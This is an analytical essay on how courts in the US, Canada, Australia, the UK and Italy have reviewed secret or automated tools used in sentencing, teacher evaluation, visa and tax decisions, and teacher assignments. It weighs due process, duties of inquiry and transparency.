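Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but worried that the majority used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. She wrote that considering a score means observing it and weighing it along with other factors, while relying on it means depending on it. She would permit courts to consider a score but regarded relying on one as a violation of due process.

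The distinction is easy to define but hard to apply to a transcript. The state's own lawyers described the same sentencing remarks differently in two courts. In 2016 the Wisconsin Department of Justice told the state Supreme Court that Horne "did rely on COMPAS at sentencing" and was entitled to. Loomis lost there and asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. The department then argued in its *Brief in Opposition* (2017) that Horne had based the sentence "entirely upon independent considerations". Between the two filings, the state Supreme Court had made reliance a problem.

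An appeal court has two kinds of evidence about how a judge used a score: what the judge said at sentencing, and what the judge says when someone challenges the sentence. At sentencing, Horne named the risk tools among his grounds for refusing probation. His later assurance may have been sincere, but he could not check it, because he could not sentence Loomis again without having seen the scores.

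The requirement of independent reasons doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the crime and the offender's record would justify a prison sentence of four to seven years, and a high score leads the judge to impose six years instead of five. The judge can truthfully list reasons that support six years, and an appeal court will find them sufficient, but the offender still serves an extra year because of the score.

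A risk score also gives weaker support to a judge's conclusion when both are based on the same facts. Horne concluded from Loomis's record that Loomis was likely to reoffend, then noted that the COMPAS scores supported this conclusion. But those scores were based largely on the same record. They added something only if COMPAS weighted the record better than Horne did, and he could not see how it was weighted.

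Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* points out a paradox in the ruling. If a court may use a secret tool only when the sentence would have been the same without it, there is no reason to use the tool, but if the tool can change the sentence, the constitutional question remains. Defenders of the ruling could reply that the scores have other uses, such as setting the conditions of probation, but when a court is deciding whether to refuse probation, a score with any weight must change the result in some close cases.

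Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority but wanted judges to explain on the record the tool's relevance to the case and its strengths and weaknesses. She noted that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The court "needed all the help it could get," she wrote, yet it had refused, without explanation, to accept a brief from Northpointe.

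Her proposal would give an appeal court more to examine than the majority's test does. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS. A judge who wants to avoid an appeal therefore has a reason to read the score without mentioning it. A duty to discuss the score would counter that incentive, although a judge can describe a secret tool's strengths and weaknesses only in general terms.

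### Whether a warning is enough

The majority in *State v. Loomis* expected its written cautions to help judges decide how much weight a score deserves. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case argues that they are unlikely to. The cautions mention "questions" about minority offenders without naming the studies or indicating how serious the criticism is, so a judge who reads only the cautions doesn't learn how sceptical to be. One analysis, by the news organisation ProPublica, had found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants, a finding that Northpointe disputed.

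The comment also describes pressures to trust the score. Professional bodies endorse risk assessment, and some states require it. People tend to give more weight to evidence that is numerical and appears expert, so a judge could trust a score over the offender's own account. People also tend to anchor on a number they have seen, shifting their later judgements towards it even when they know it is weak evidence. A judge may raise a sentence this way without realising it, which is another reason to doubt assurances that a score made no difference. The comment proposes that courts exclude secret tools, or restrict their use until more studies exist.

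Experiments are needed to establish how strongly judges anchor on risk scores, but the missing information is a problem even for a judge with no biases. In the earlier arithmetic, she has to raise *d*, the share of wrong scores she rejects, without raising *f*, the share of right scores she rejects. Based on the corrections department's figure of 10 per cent, she should disagree with about one score in ten. To identify which one, she needs to know something about the offender that the tool left out or weighted badly. She may well know of a new job or a recent illness. But if she cannot see which facts COMPAS has already counted, she may adjust for the same fact twice, or assume that the score includes something it leaves out.

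### The defence of the ruling

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2017), filed at the US Supreme Court's request, defended the result more carefully than the Wisconsin court had. American judges have long had wide discretion over the information they use at sentencing. The Supreme Court had found violations of due process where judges relied on seriously false information, such as convictions that never happened, but Loomis did not claim that any of his data were false. Appeal courts also allow federal judges to receive a confidential sentencing recommendation from the probation office, as long as the defendant can see the facts behind it. On that view, a COMPAS score is like the probation office's recommendation, in that the defendant can challenge the facts but cannot see the reasoning.

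The state had made a similar comparison with psychiatrists, who may testify that a defendant is dangerous even though nobody can know exactly how they weighed each factor. It also argued that researchers can test COMPAS without the formula by recording people's scores and following them for several years to see who reoffends. Such studies had found accuracy of between 0.66 and 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The figure is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, so between 27 and 34 of every 100 such pairs are ranked in the wrong order. In its brief, the state called this accuracy moderate and better than a judge's unaided intuition.

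The point about validation is good, because a secret tool with a strong record may deserve more trust than an untested open one, and excluding risk scores could hurt low-risk offenders who would otherwise avoid prison. But nobody had completed a validation study in Wisconsin, and a study of thousands of people cannot show whether the tool was wrong about Loomis. The comparison with psychiatrists is less convincing, because a lawyer can ask a psychiatrist under cross-examination what she would have concluded if one fact had been different.

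The U.S. Department of Justice defended the ruling only narrowly. It conceded that an undisclosed method could contain errors that a defendant "cannot effectively counter through other types of evidence". It said secrecy might violate due process if the defendant could not see the inputs, or if the score fed into a formula that set a presumptive sentence. Wisconsin could have used risk assessment without secrecy because, as the department noted, Ohio, Indiana and Missouri had developed public tools that let defendants see every variable and its weight.

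The department advised the U.S. Supreme Court not to take the case, partly because Horne had said that the score had not changed the sentence. The Court declined to hear it in *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2017). Declining a case does not endorse the lower court's decision, so the ruling binds Wisconsin's courts, but courts elsewhere can choose whether to follow it.

### The Houston teachers

Seven weeks earlier, a federal judge in Texas had considered a secret score, with a great deal of evidence about how it was used. From 2011 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a system owned by the software company SAS. EVAAS estimated how much a teacher's pupils had improved on standardised tests compared with the state average, and divided the result by its margin of error. Teachers who scored below −2 fell into the lowest of five categories. Student performance made up half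 of a teacher's appraisal at first and 30 per cent later.

The teachers' union and several teachers sued. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss their claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure. The ruling allowed the claim to go to trial without finally deciding whether the district had broken the law, but Judge Stephen Smith made his view of the evidence clear.

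Teachers facing dismissal have a right to know the cause in enough detail to show any error. SAS kept its software secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district never checked the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, even with far more access to the code than any teacher had. Smith was most troubled by the district's reason for not promptly correcting a score it knew to be wrong. Changing one teacher's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, and could change every other teacher's score. A teacher could therefore verify her own score only if she had the data behind everyone else's.

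Smith relied on a 1982 case in which the government dismissed two air traffic controllers over drug tests after the laboratory destroyed their urine samples. An appeal court held that a description of the laboratory's general methods was not enough, because the controllers needed to test the samples themselves. Houston's general guides to EVAAS were inadequate for the same reason. The district objected that the Constitution could not force SAS to give up its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but said the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the secrets alone. Courts that treat secrecy as a conflict between a company's property and an individual's rights tend to overlook that a public body can stop basing serious decisions on scores it cannot explain.

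The district also made the argument that had succeeded in Wisconsin, that the score was only "one factor" that a hearing officer might or might not consider. Smith rejected this because documents showed that the district had made low value-added results a ground for not renewing contracts, set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and judged principals partly on progress towards that goal. Given these policies, he wrote, it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer could freely disregard the score.

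Smith cited the Wisconsin ruling in a footnote, as a case about a "non-determinative factor", and did not criticise it. But to judge whether a score determined a decision, he looked at what the institution expected its officials to do, whereas the Wisconsin court had accepted one judge's account of his own reasoning. Smith's approach is closer to the later European test, which depends on whether the decision-maker draws strongly on a score. It is also easier to apply, because policies and targets leave written evidence, unlike a judge's private reasoning.

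The teachers also alleged that the district pressed supervisors to bring their ratings of classroom teaching into line with the EVAAS scores. The district denied it, and Smith found enough evidence on both sides to leave the dispute open. If the allegation was true, a hearing officer who saw a poor score and a poor classroom rating would have taken them for independent reasons, even though the supervisor had based the rating on the score.

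Smith's ruling supported the teachers' right to check their scores for accuracy, but by accuracy he meant only that SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data. He rejected their separate claim that EVAAS was too poor a measure of teaching to be lawful, holding that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools".

The district settled the case in October 2017 (Education Week, 2017). According to the American Federation of Teachers, the national union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores that the teachers could not independently test or challenge. The settlement ended the case before a trial or an appeal court could confirm Smith's reasoning.

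The teachers facing the loss of their jobs fared better than Loomis, who faced prison, partly because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing and convicted defendants have weaker procedural rights than they had at trial. Another reason is that the teachers could prove how the district used its scores, while Loomis had only the transcript of one hearing and the judge's later explanation of it.

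### Withheld answers in Kansas

John Walls had less information than Loomis. He pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat in Kansas, and the normal sentence for someone with his record was probation. A court officer assessed him with the LSI-R (Level of Service Inventory-Revised), a questionnaire that scores risks and needs, and he scored high on both. Walls objected that he had no history of violence and no drink or drug problem. When his lawyer asked for the full assessment, the court provided only the cover page, which showed total scores under general headings.

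The Kansas Court of Appeals set aside the sentence in *State v Walls* (2017). State law required judges to give the defence the presentence report, which included the assessment. Withholding the assessment also violated due process. Under Kansas law, a judge could order the stricter form of probation that Walls received only if the LSI-R rated him at least a moderate risk. The judge therefore had to rely on the score, so Walls had to be able to challenge it.

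Under the Wisconsin test, the same score would have been determinative, because independent reasoning could not have put Walls on the stricter programme if the questionnaire had rated him a low risk. The case also shows that whether a score is determinative is a poor guide to how much disclosure people need. A statute can make a score decisive for a fairly minor matter, such as who supervises a man on probation, while a score that is officially only one factor may influence whether another man goes to prison.

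The Kansas court ordered disclosure of the questions, Walls's answers and the points assigned to each answer. This was more than Loomis received, because the points showed how much each answer contributed to the total, and Walls could dispute the ones that most affected the score. The court excluded proprietary material only because Walls had not asked for any, so it did not have to choose between a defendant's rights and a company's secrets. The opinion is unpublished, which reduces its value as a precedent.

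Other defendants have challenged risk scores too late to get a ruling. In *State v. Gordon* (2018), the Iowa Supreme Court declined to rule on a due process challenge to risk scores because the defendant had not raised it at sentencing. Loomis had not disputed his scores at his sentencing hearing either, but he put the issue on the record by bringing an expert to a later hearing before the same judge. A lawyer who first sees a risk score in the presentence report may have little time to find an expert, and a secret method makes it harder to know what to ask.

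## Visa and tax decisions: did an official decide?

A judge sentenced Loomis in open court, so he at least knew who had sentenced him and what the judge had said about the scores. Visa and tax decisions usually arrive by letter, and the recipient can't tell how much of the work an official did. In Canada, judges have treated the official's part in a visa decision as a reason not to examine the software. In an Australian tax case, the court held that there was no decision without a human thought process, which helped the tax office because the official had not thought about the letter. In the United Kingdom, a rule from the 1970s about how well informed a minister must be may require officials to learn something about the systems they rely on.

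### Chinook and the Canadian visa officer

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian citizen, applied in 2021 for a Canadian work permit for entrepreneurs so that he could start a business installing and servicing lifts and escalators. Five months later, an officer at the Canadian embassy in Ankara refused the application, saying that Haghshenas had not shown he would leave Canada at the end of his stay. Haghshenas asked a court to set the refusal aside. He argued, among other things, that the officer had used a program called Chinook, and that no decision made with it could be reasonable until the government explained how machine learning had replaced human input.

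Canada's immigration department developed Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel, in 2018 to handle a growing number of temporary visa applications. One module takes details such as age and marital status from the department's case management system and arranges them in columns. Another offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt to the applicant. Officers can open the application documents while using Chinook. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, report the department's position that Chinook contains no artificial intelligence and does not recommend decisions.

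Haghshenas was therefore probably wrong about the technology, but the court didn't find out. According to Prehar's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, nobody briefed the judge on how Chinook worked, and the government did not dispute Haghshenas's description. The Federal Court of Canada still dismissed his case in *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). Justice Henry Brown accepted that the decision "had input assembled by artificial intelligence" but called this irrelevant, because a visa officer had made the decision. The court had to assess whether the decision was reasonable and the procedure fair. Brown held that setting aside a reasonable decision because of the software behind it would "elevate process over substance".

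If the officer's presence is enough to show that an official decided when a spreadsheet was used, it would also be enough when a trained model scored every applicant.

The officer still had to give reasons that would survive review. *Vavilov*, a 2019 ruling of the Supreme Court of Canada, requires the reasoning behind an official decision to be justified, transparent and intelligible, and to "add up". But Canadian courts expect little detail from visa officers, since foreign applicants have no unqualified right to enter the country. An officer need not warn applicants of a likely refusal or mention every document, and judges presume that the officer considered all the evidence. The officer also need not send the notes that contain the detailed reasons. When Haghshenas complained that he had received only the refusal letter, Brown replied that he should have asked for the notes.

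Those notes were short but specific. The business plan forecast profits of more than $540,000 in the first year without evidence of a single client. It budgeted for an office but not a warehouse, put the engineer's salary below the provincial average, and contained no proof that the company had the licence it needed. Notes like these are good evidence that someone had read the plan, although a language model could now produce something similar. They are less convincing as reasons for the refusal, because Brown did not ask how a weak business plan showed that its author would overstay.

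The officer's reasons also don't show what happened before the file reached the officer. Prehar describes a separate tool that sorts applications by complexity and appears to approve the eligibility of the simplest ones automatically. Suppose two applicants submit equally weak plans, and the tool approves one and sends the other to an officer, who finds the weaknesses and refuses it. The officer's notes would be accurate and reasonable, but a judge could not tell from them that the tool had treated the two applicants differently.

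### Requests for Chinook's records

Other applicants soon brought similar challenges. In *Raja v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), a man whose work permit application had failed argued before the Federal Court of Canada that Chinook let officers process many files at once without assessing them properly. Karas and Asadi explain that he lost because he had no evidence that the software had made the officer overlook anything important in his case.

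Applicants who challenged the reasons for refusal did better. In two student visa cases in 2023, *Safarian* and *Khosravi*, Justice Grammond set aside refusals that consisted largely of stock phrases or did not respond to the applicant's study plan. He did not object to stock phrases in themselves, but he had to be satisfied that the officer had thought about the facts. In *Khosravi* he added that a decision may well be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer "a truncated vision of the application", but he did not know whether Chinook had done so.

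The fullest examination of Chinook came a year later, in the Federal Court of Canada's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024). Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, had a place on a management course in Canada and wanted to use the training to restart a production business that had stopped during the pandemic. An officer saw no "logical progression" in this plan. The officer also thought she would have too little reason to go home because her son was travelling with her, although her husband was staying in Iran. Justice Michael Battista found that the officer had explained neither ground and ordered a different officer to decide again.

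Mehrara had also argued that the court could not review the decision properly without seeing what Chinook had shown the officer. She asked for three kinds of material:

- Working notes, which are an officer's temporary reminders while handling a file. Battista held that the officer's final notes replace them and that only the final notes count as reasons.
- Risk indicators, which warn officers about patterns of concern. A separate tool searches past applications for features linked to problems such as misrepresentation or crime. The department's records showed no indicator on Mehrara's file, and the officer testified that she did not know what the indicators were.
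- The spreadsheets themselves, which combine this material with information already in the case management system.

Battista held that the government had to produce only documents relevant to the alleged error. That error was a mismatch between Mehrara's evidence and the officer's reasons, which Battista could see without the spreadsheets. He also refused to drop the presumption that officers using Chinook have considered all the evidence. He said that if an officer's reasons leave out something important, an applicant can prove the omission from the reasons alone.

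That answer is fair for a tool that only rearranges what the applicant sent. Battista stressed that Chinook, at least in its current form, adds no outside information and does not characterise the evidence. A risk indicator is different because it gives the officer information about other people that the applicant has never seen and cannot correct.

The records would be hard to obtain in such a case. Battista held that the proper procedure was a motion asking the court to order production. Mehrara's lawyers had thought a motion pointless because the department deletes the material every day. An applicant who follows *Raja* must therefore prove how the software affected the decision after the department has destroyed the best evidence of it. Battista acknowledged this difficulty. He warned that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", especially where risk indicators are present, and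 that the duty to justify public power would mean little if nobody had "a basic understanding" of how officials use it. He did not order the department to stop the deletion, but he said that if a motion fails because nothing remains, the court should consider the missing information when deciding whether the decision was justified. An applicant with a risk indicator on file could use that passage to argue that the government should bear the consequences of the deletion.

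*Mehrara* is the latest ruling in Karas and Asadi's July 2026 overview. They conclude that the Federal Court has not prohibited Chinook or found its use unfair in itself, and that applicants must connect the software to a specific error.

### The tax letter that nobody read

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office 1,156,787.72 Australian dollars, of which about 335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest, and an officer in Hobart, Mr Celantano, discussed the request with both of them. On 8 December the office sent Pintarich a letter thanking him for his promise to pay and adding, "We agree to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43". According to the next paragraph, this figure included an estimated amount of interest. Pintarich paid the full sum by the deadline, 30 January 2015. More than a year later, the office cancelled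 only a very small part of the interest and held him liable for the rest.

Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest and could not use it again. Celantano testified that he had not made any decision. He had typed some data into one of hundreds of templates for bulk letters, and a computer had generated the letter and sent it from another location. He had not read it and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. He had also believed, wrongly, that he lacked the authority to cancel such a large amount. A few days before the letter, he had noted that Pintarich should pay the tax while the office considered the interest, which supported his account.

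In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three Federal Court of Australia judges agreed with Pintarich that the letter's natural meaning was that the payment would settle both the tax and the interest. He lost by two votes to one because Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that the letter did not record a decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that they required an official to reach a conclusion through a mental process and an outward act to express that conclusion. The letter was an outward act, but no official had reached the conclusion it expressed. The tax office was therefore free to decide about the interest for the first time in 2016.

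Justice Kerr dissented. The majority had taken its test from *Semunigus*, in which a refugee tribunal member signed a decision and handed it to the registry, and the applicant's adviser sent in more arguments later that day. The judge had to determine whether the decision was already final when the arguments arrived. Nobody doubted that the tribunal member had thought about the case, so the judge had no reason to consider cases where an official had not thought at all. Kerr accepted that decisions generally involve a mental process but denied that they always do. People sometimes decide without deliberate thought, or issue a decision that differs from the one they intended. Judges do this too, which is why a "slip rule" lets them correct accidental errors in their orders. Kerr also argued that the legal idea of a decision had to take account of the automated systems that government departments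 already used for bulk decisions.

The tax office could instead have accepted that the letter was a decision and argued that a legal error made it invalid, since Australian authorities may in some circumstances replace an invalid decision. Kerr pointed out that the office had chosen not to argue this. That argument would have required it to identify an error serious enough to undo its own decision. Under the majority's test, it needed only to show that its officer had never applied his mind to the question.

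The majority's result has some merit, since a careless choice of template should not necessarily cost the public about 300,000 dollars, and Celantano's earlier note makes his evidence credible. But the test depends on facts that only the office knows. Kerr found nothing that should have warned Pintarich that the letter was not the outcome of his discussions with Celantano. People can't safely rely on a favourable letter from an authority if the authority can later prove that no official had considered it.

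The Australian tax office succeeded because an officer had not made a decision, whereas the Canadian government succeeded in *Haghshenas* because an officer had. Neither man could tell from his letter what the official had done.

Under the majority's test, if a computer refuses an application and no official considers it, the refusal may not be a decision either, which leaves the applicant unsure what to challenge. Parliament can avoid this by treating a computer's output as the agency's own decision, as Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 does for the agency that registers business names.

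Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, expects British judges to face the same question. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, Sales (2025) said that courts would have to determine whether an automated system's output is a "decision" under the particular statute. A public body should first ask whether it has the power to decide in this way at all, because a statute that lets a minister act through officials may not let the minister act through software. Sales thought this might not be a significant problem where a human takes an active part in each case. In an earlier lecture, *Information Law and Automated Governance*, Sales (2023) observed that keeping a human in the loop "gives lawyers comfort".

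### The *Tameside* duty and AI recommendations

The comfort may be misplaced if the official knows too little to decide properly. English law's rule on this comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The local council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools, which admit pupils of all abilities. After an election, a new council decided to keep the grammar schools. It had to select pupils for them before the school year began, but teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Education Secretary considered the council's decision unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the original plan.

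The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against the minister in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside*, reported in 1977. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether it was unreasonable for the council to go ahead, and an imperfect selection procedure alone would not make that unreasonable. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers.

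*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Samiul Huq, 2026) applies this duty to officials who act on AI recommendations. (He is not the Huq who proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.) The duty is useful here because it applies to human decisions, whereas the specific safeguards for automated decisions in UK data protection law do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved.

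Samiul Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry must cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. An official who follows a recommendation is using it as information, and its reliability depends on the system's training data, design and testing. An official who knows the facts of the case but nothing about the system may not have enough information to justify relying on the recommendation. How much the official must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system.

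Under this approach, an officer using Chinook would mainly need to know whether its columns left anything out. An officer who refused people because of a risk indicator would need to know much more, such as how often the indicator is wrong.

English courts may not go that far, because they leave authorities a lot of freedom over what to investigate. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute about the reburial of King Richard III, the High Court held that the choice of what inquiries to make is mainly the authority's. A claimant can't win by showing that further inquiries would have been sensible or even desirable. The court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, so the missing information must be important enough to make the decision irrational. The Court of Appeal gave claimants some help in *Balajigari* (2019), where it said that the wider an official's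 discretion, the more important it is that the official has the relevant information.

The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Samiul Huq thinks the existing standard is sufficient. He argues that if an authority relies substantially on a recommendation, information about the system may become so central that deciding without it would be irrational.

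Suppose a benefits office uses software to flag suspicious claims. If it stops payments to everyone the software flags, and nobody has ever asked how often the flags are wrong, a court could find that no reasonable authority would have thought it had enough information. If the office has tested the software on claimants in general but not on self-employed people, whose incomes vary, a self-employed claimant would probably lose, because the extra test would have been desirable but its absence doesn't obviously make the decision irrational. The claimant would have a stronger case if the office had already seen signs of a problem with that group.

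A third possibility is that the office has tested the software thoroughly but has not told the official who handles the claims anything about the results. A court might well hold that the authority as a whole had informed itself, even though the official still could not tell a sound flag from a mistaken one. The *Tameside* duty would then stop an authority from using a system it had never examined, but would not ensure that the official could oversee the system.

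Sales would expect more of the individual official. In a 2025 lecture, he suggested that courts ask whether the human decision-maker has considered how the system's inputs relate to the purpose of the decision, how accurate the system is in actual use, what important factors it leaves out, and how uncertain the link is between its inputs and its prediction. He based these questions on a different rule, that officials must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. A judge's lecture does not bind any court, but an official who could answer all four questions would have most of the information a reviewer needs.

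The seriousness of the decision may also matter. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, reads the recent case *AH and IS* as a sign that the Home Secretary has a heavier duty of inquiry in some decisions to detain migrants. If courts require more inquiry where liberty is at stake, Samiul Huq's argument would apply more strongly to an AI recommendation to detain someone than to one about a parking permit. The Court of Appeal has already faulted a police force for not checking its facial recognition software for bias, though under equality law rather than the *Tameside* duty.

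A claimant who relies on *Tameside* must first find out what the authority knew. Judges in judicial review cases rarely order disclosure of documents or hear witnesses, and instead rely on the authority's duty to explain the relevant facts candidly. Sales expects challenges to automated systems to need more. Claimants may need to see the code, under confidentiality orders if it is commercially sensitive, and courts may have to hear experts and let the other side question them.

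Few cases reach a court. Lawyers and campaigners told the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, that they often could not find out what part automation had played in a client's case (Leslie, 2024, *AI and automation*). They also said that authorities routinely rejected their freedom of information requests by claiming that disclosure could harm law enforcement. Many disputes end before they reach a court because the authority resolves the client's immediate problem, which leaves the system in use for everyone else. Leslie suggests a statutory duty on public authorities to publish details of their algorithmic tools under an existing government standard, so that people would no longer have to uncover the tools themselves.

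## Teacher assignments by algorithm in Italy

An Italian teachers' union won a court order for the source code of a program that had transferred teachers around the country, whereas freedom of information requests about algorithms often fail in Britain. In cases about that program and an earlier one that had placed newly hired teachers, Italy's highest administrative court set conditions for automated decisions by public bodies.

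A school reform, Law 107/2015, authorised the education ministry to hire large numbers of teachers on permanent contracts. Candidates ranked all of Italy's provinces in order of preference. Those qualified to support pupils with disabilities also said whether they preferred support posts or ordinary ones. The ministry was supposed to consider each candidate's provinces in order and, within each province, follow the candidate's preference for type of post. It hired in phases. Phase B filled vacancies left over from ordinary recruitment, and phase C filled extra posts meant to widen what schools taught and cover short absences.

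In 2015 the Italian education ministry used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to posts. That September, in phase B of the hiring, a group of upper-secondary teachers on the Bari lists were offered posts in distant provinces, in lower-secondary schools and in subjects they had never taught. A few weeks later, in phase C, teachers with lower scores got posts in their own province and subject. The Bari group complained that the ministry had given no reasons and that no official had considered their individual cases. In 2016 the ministry also used an algorithm for transfers between provinces, and teachers hired in phase C complained that it had sent them far from home although there were free posts in the provinces they had chosen.

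### The source code

The Gilda teachers' union asked the ministry for the transfer algorithm. In September 2016 the ministry handed over a memorandum by its contractor, HPE Services, which described in Italian how the program prepared the data, assigned areas and schools, and published the results. The union objected that the description left out some conditions in the collective agreement on transfers. The ministry refused to supply the source code, arguing that it was not an administrative document and that copyright protected it.

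The regional administrative court in Rome, TAR Lazio (2017), ordered the ministry to disclose the program's code. Because the program alone determined each teacher's post, the court treated it as an administrative act, which the people affected have a right to see. The ministry's choice to automate work that officials would otherwise have done by hand could not reduce the teachers' rights. Most citizens cannot read code, but that was no reason to withhold it, because they can hire someone who can. Copyright did not prevent disclosure, because it protects the owner's commercial interests and the union wanted a copy only to defend its members.

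TAR Lazio accepted that the memorandum made the program understandable to an ordinary citizen. But the memorandum was one party's description of how its own software was supposed to handle teachers' preferences. Only the code could show whether the programmers had made mistakes that caused the software to handle them differently.

The union commissioned a report on the code from a group of engineers, who concluded that gaps in the material ruled out a full check. According to the union's account of the report, published by the local news site Molise Tabloid, the program was needlessly complicated and written in two languages, one of them the decades-old COBOL. Some lines of code were missing, as were files that the program used and the documentation of its database. The engineers also couldn't tell whether the ministry or the contractor had prepared the input data. Since the union paid for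 the report, its harsh verdict on the programming deserves some caution, but the ministry could easily have disproved the claim about missing files by producing them.

The legal commentary *Considerazioni sul procedimento di reclutamento algoritmico* also argues that access to source code does not by itself satisfy the principle of transparency. A teacher would have needed the scores and preferences of everyone competing for the same posts, as well as the complete program, to reproduce her own assignment. The Houston teachers had the same problem with their scores. TAR Lazio's *Sì al diritto di accesso all'algoritmo di calcolo del software* (2019) nevertheless extended the right to source code to candidates in an examination for head teachers.

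### From prohibition to conditions

In a 2018 ruling on the transfers, TAR Lazio objected to the automation itself, because the ministry had left the whole procedure to an unknown algorithm and done no administrative work of its own. Computers were supposed to be only tools for the officials who decide. In another transfer case, TAR Lazio's *Sentenza del 27.5.2019, n. 6606* (2019) explained that when a decision comes without reasons, neither the person affected nor the judge who later hears her case can follow how the authority reached its result.

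The Council of State, which hears appeals from the regional courts, was much more favourable to automation when it decided the Bari teachers' case in April 2019 (*Sentenza n. 2270*). It said the law should encourage software that leads directly to the final decision in standardised procedures with many applications, verifiable data and no discretion, because such software is faster and excludes careless or dishonest officials. But the rule inside the program is still an administrative rule, which people write and the machine only applies, so it must meet the same legal standards as any other.

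Above all, the rule must be "knowable". The Council of State required authorities to make known:

- who wrote the algorithm;
- the procedure they used to develop it;
- how it decides, including the priorities it assigns;
- which data they selected as relevant.

The authority must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, in terms that citizens and judges can understand. For the hiring program, the ministry might explain that it fills all phase B posts before it opens phase C, and that within a phase the candidate with the higher score goes first. A judge must then be able to review how the program was built, what data it used, how the authority handled the data, and whether the rule itself is reasonable.

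The Council of State ruled against the ministry because nobody could understand how the algorithm had distributed the posts, and it considered this enough to invalidate the procedure. The results also appeared to breach the statutory order of preferences. In 2017 the same court had ordered the ministry to reconsider the teachers' posts without relying on automation, and by the 2018–19 school year all the teachers were working in upper-secondary schools.

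In December 2019 the same court decided the ministry's appeal against the 2018 transfer ruling. The ministry lost again, but in the Council of State's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019) the judges replaced TAR Lazio's reasoning with three principles, which they drew mainly from the GDPR:

- **Knowability.** People have a right to know that an automated decision concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic, in a form they can understand.
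- **Non-exclusivity.** The process must include a human contribution capable of checking, validating or refuting the automated decision.
- **Non-discrimination.** The authority must correct inaccurate data, minimise errors and prevent discriminatory effects, for example on grounds of ethnic origin, health or political opinion. This applies even if the algorithm is fully knowable and is not the only basis for the decision.

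The ministry had argued that the algorithm merely put its directives into mathematical form. The Council of State replied that an authority must prove, rather than assume, that the program matches the law. To do so, it must at least explain what instructions it gave and how the program operated. In the Canadian visa cases, by contrast, applicants had to prove that the software had affected the decision, often after the department had deleted the records.

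The judges also dismissed the software companies' interest in confidentiality. They held that a company supplying tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with that power. The Houston court had kept the vendor's secrets protected and proposed overturning the policy instead. The Italian argument applies only to public power, and trade secrets remain a serious obstacle in private credit scoring.

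The GDPR gives limited support for the principle of non-exclusivity. The judges cited the general rule in Article 22(1) but not the exceptions in Article 22(2), one of which lets national law authorise solely automated decisions. The transfers also took place in 2016, two years before the GDPR applied. Non-exclusivity is therefore better understood as a principle of Italian administrative law that the judges supported with European material than as a strict reading of Article 22.

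Claims over the 2016 transfers continued for years. La Nuova Procedura Civile (2023), a law journal, published a judgment upholding the claim of a teacher who objected to the use of the algorithm and to the treatment of phase C teachers.

### What an official needs in order to refute a result

The Council of State said that the authority using an algorithm needs transparency as much as the people affected do. The authority with the legal power to decide must be able to verify that the results are logical and lawful, because it is responsible for them.

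An official in Bari might see that the hiring program has sent a teacher 800 kilometres away, while a colleague with a lower score has a post in the city. The official should correct the code if the program contains a mistake, or the data if someone typed the teacher's preferences incorrectly. The program may also have worked as intended. If Bari had no phase B vacancies in her subject, the program would have moved down her list of provinces, and the local posts that opened in phase C would have gone to people who did not yet have a job. The objection is then to the ministry's rule, and changing one teacher's result would be unfair to others who lost out in the same way.

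She can't tell these explanations apart if she has only the list of assignments. She needs to know the order in which the program fills posts, the priorities it applies and the data it used for this teacher, which is largely what the knowability condition covers. Without that information, she could sign or refuse to sign, but she could not refute anything. The judges in the transfer case identified one fault without seeing any code. The ministry's written rules excluded support teachers who had not served five years in such posts, and the judges could compare that exclusion with the treatment of other teachers.

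The Council of State cited *Loomis* as an example of non-exclusivity being recognised outside Europe. In *Loomis*, however, the judge's freedom to depart from the score helped justify keeping the scoring method secret. The Italian judges required both a knowable rule and a human contribution, so an authority cannot defend a secret program by pointing to the official who approved its results.

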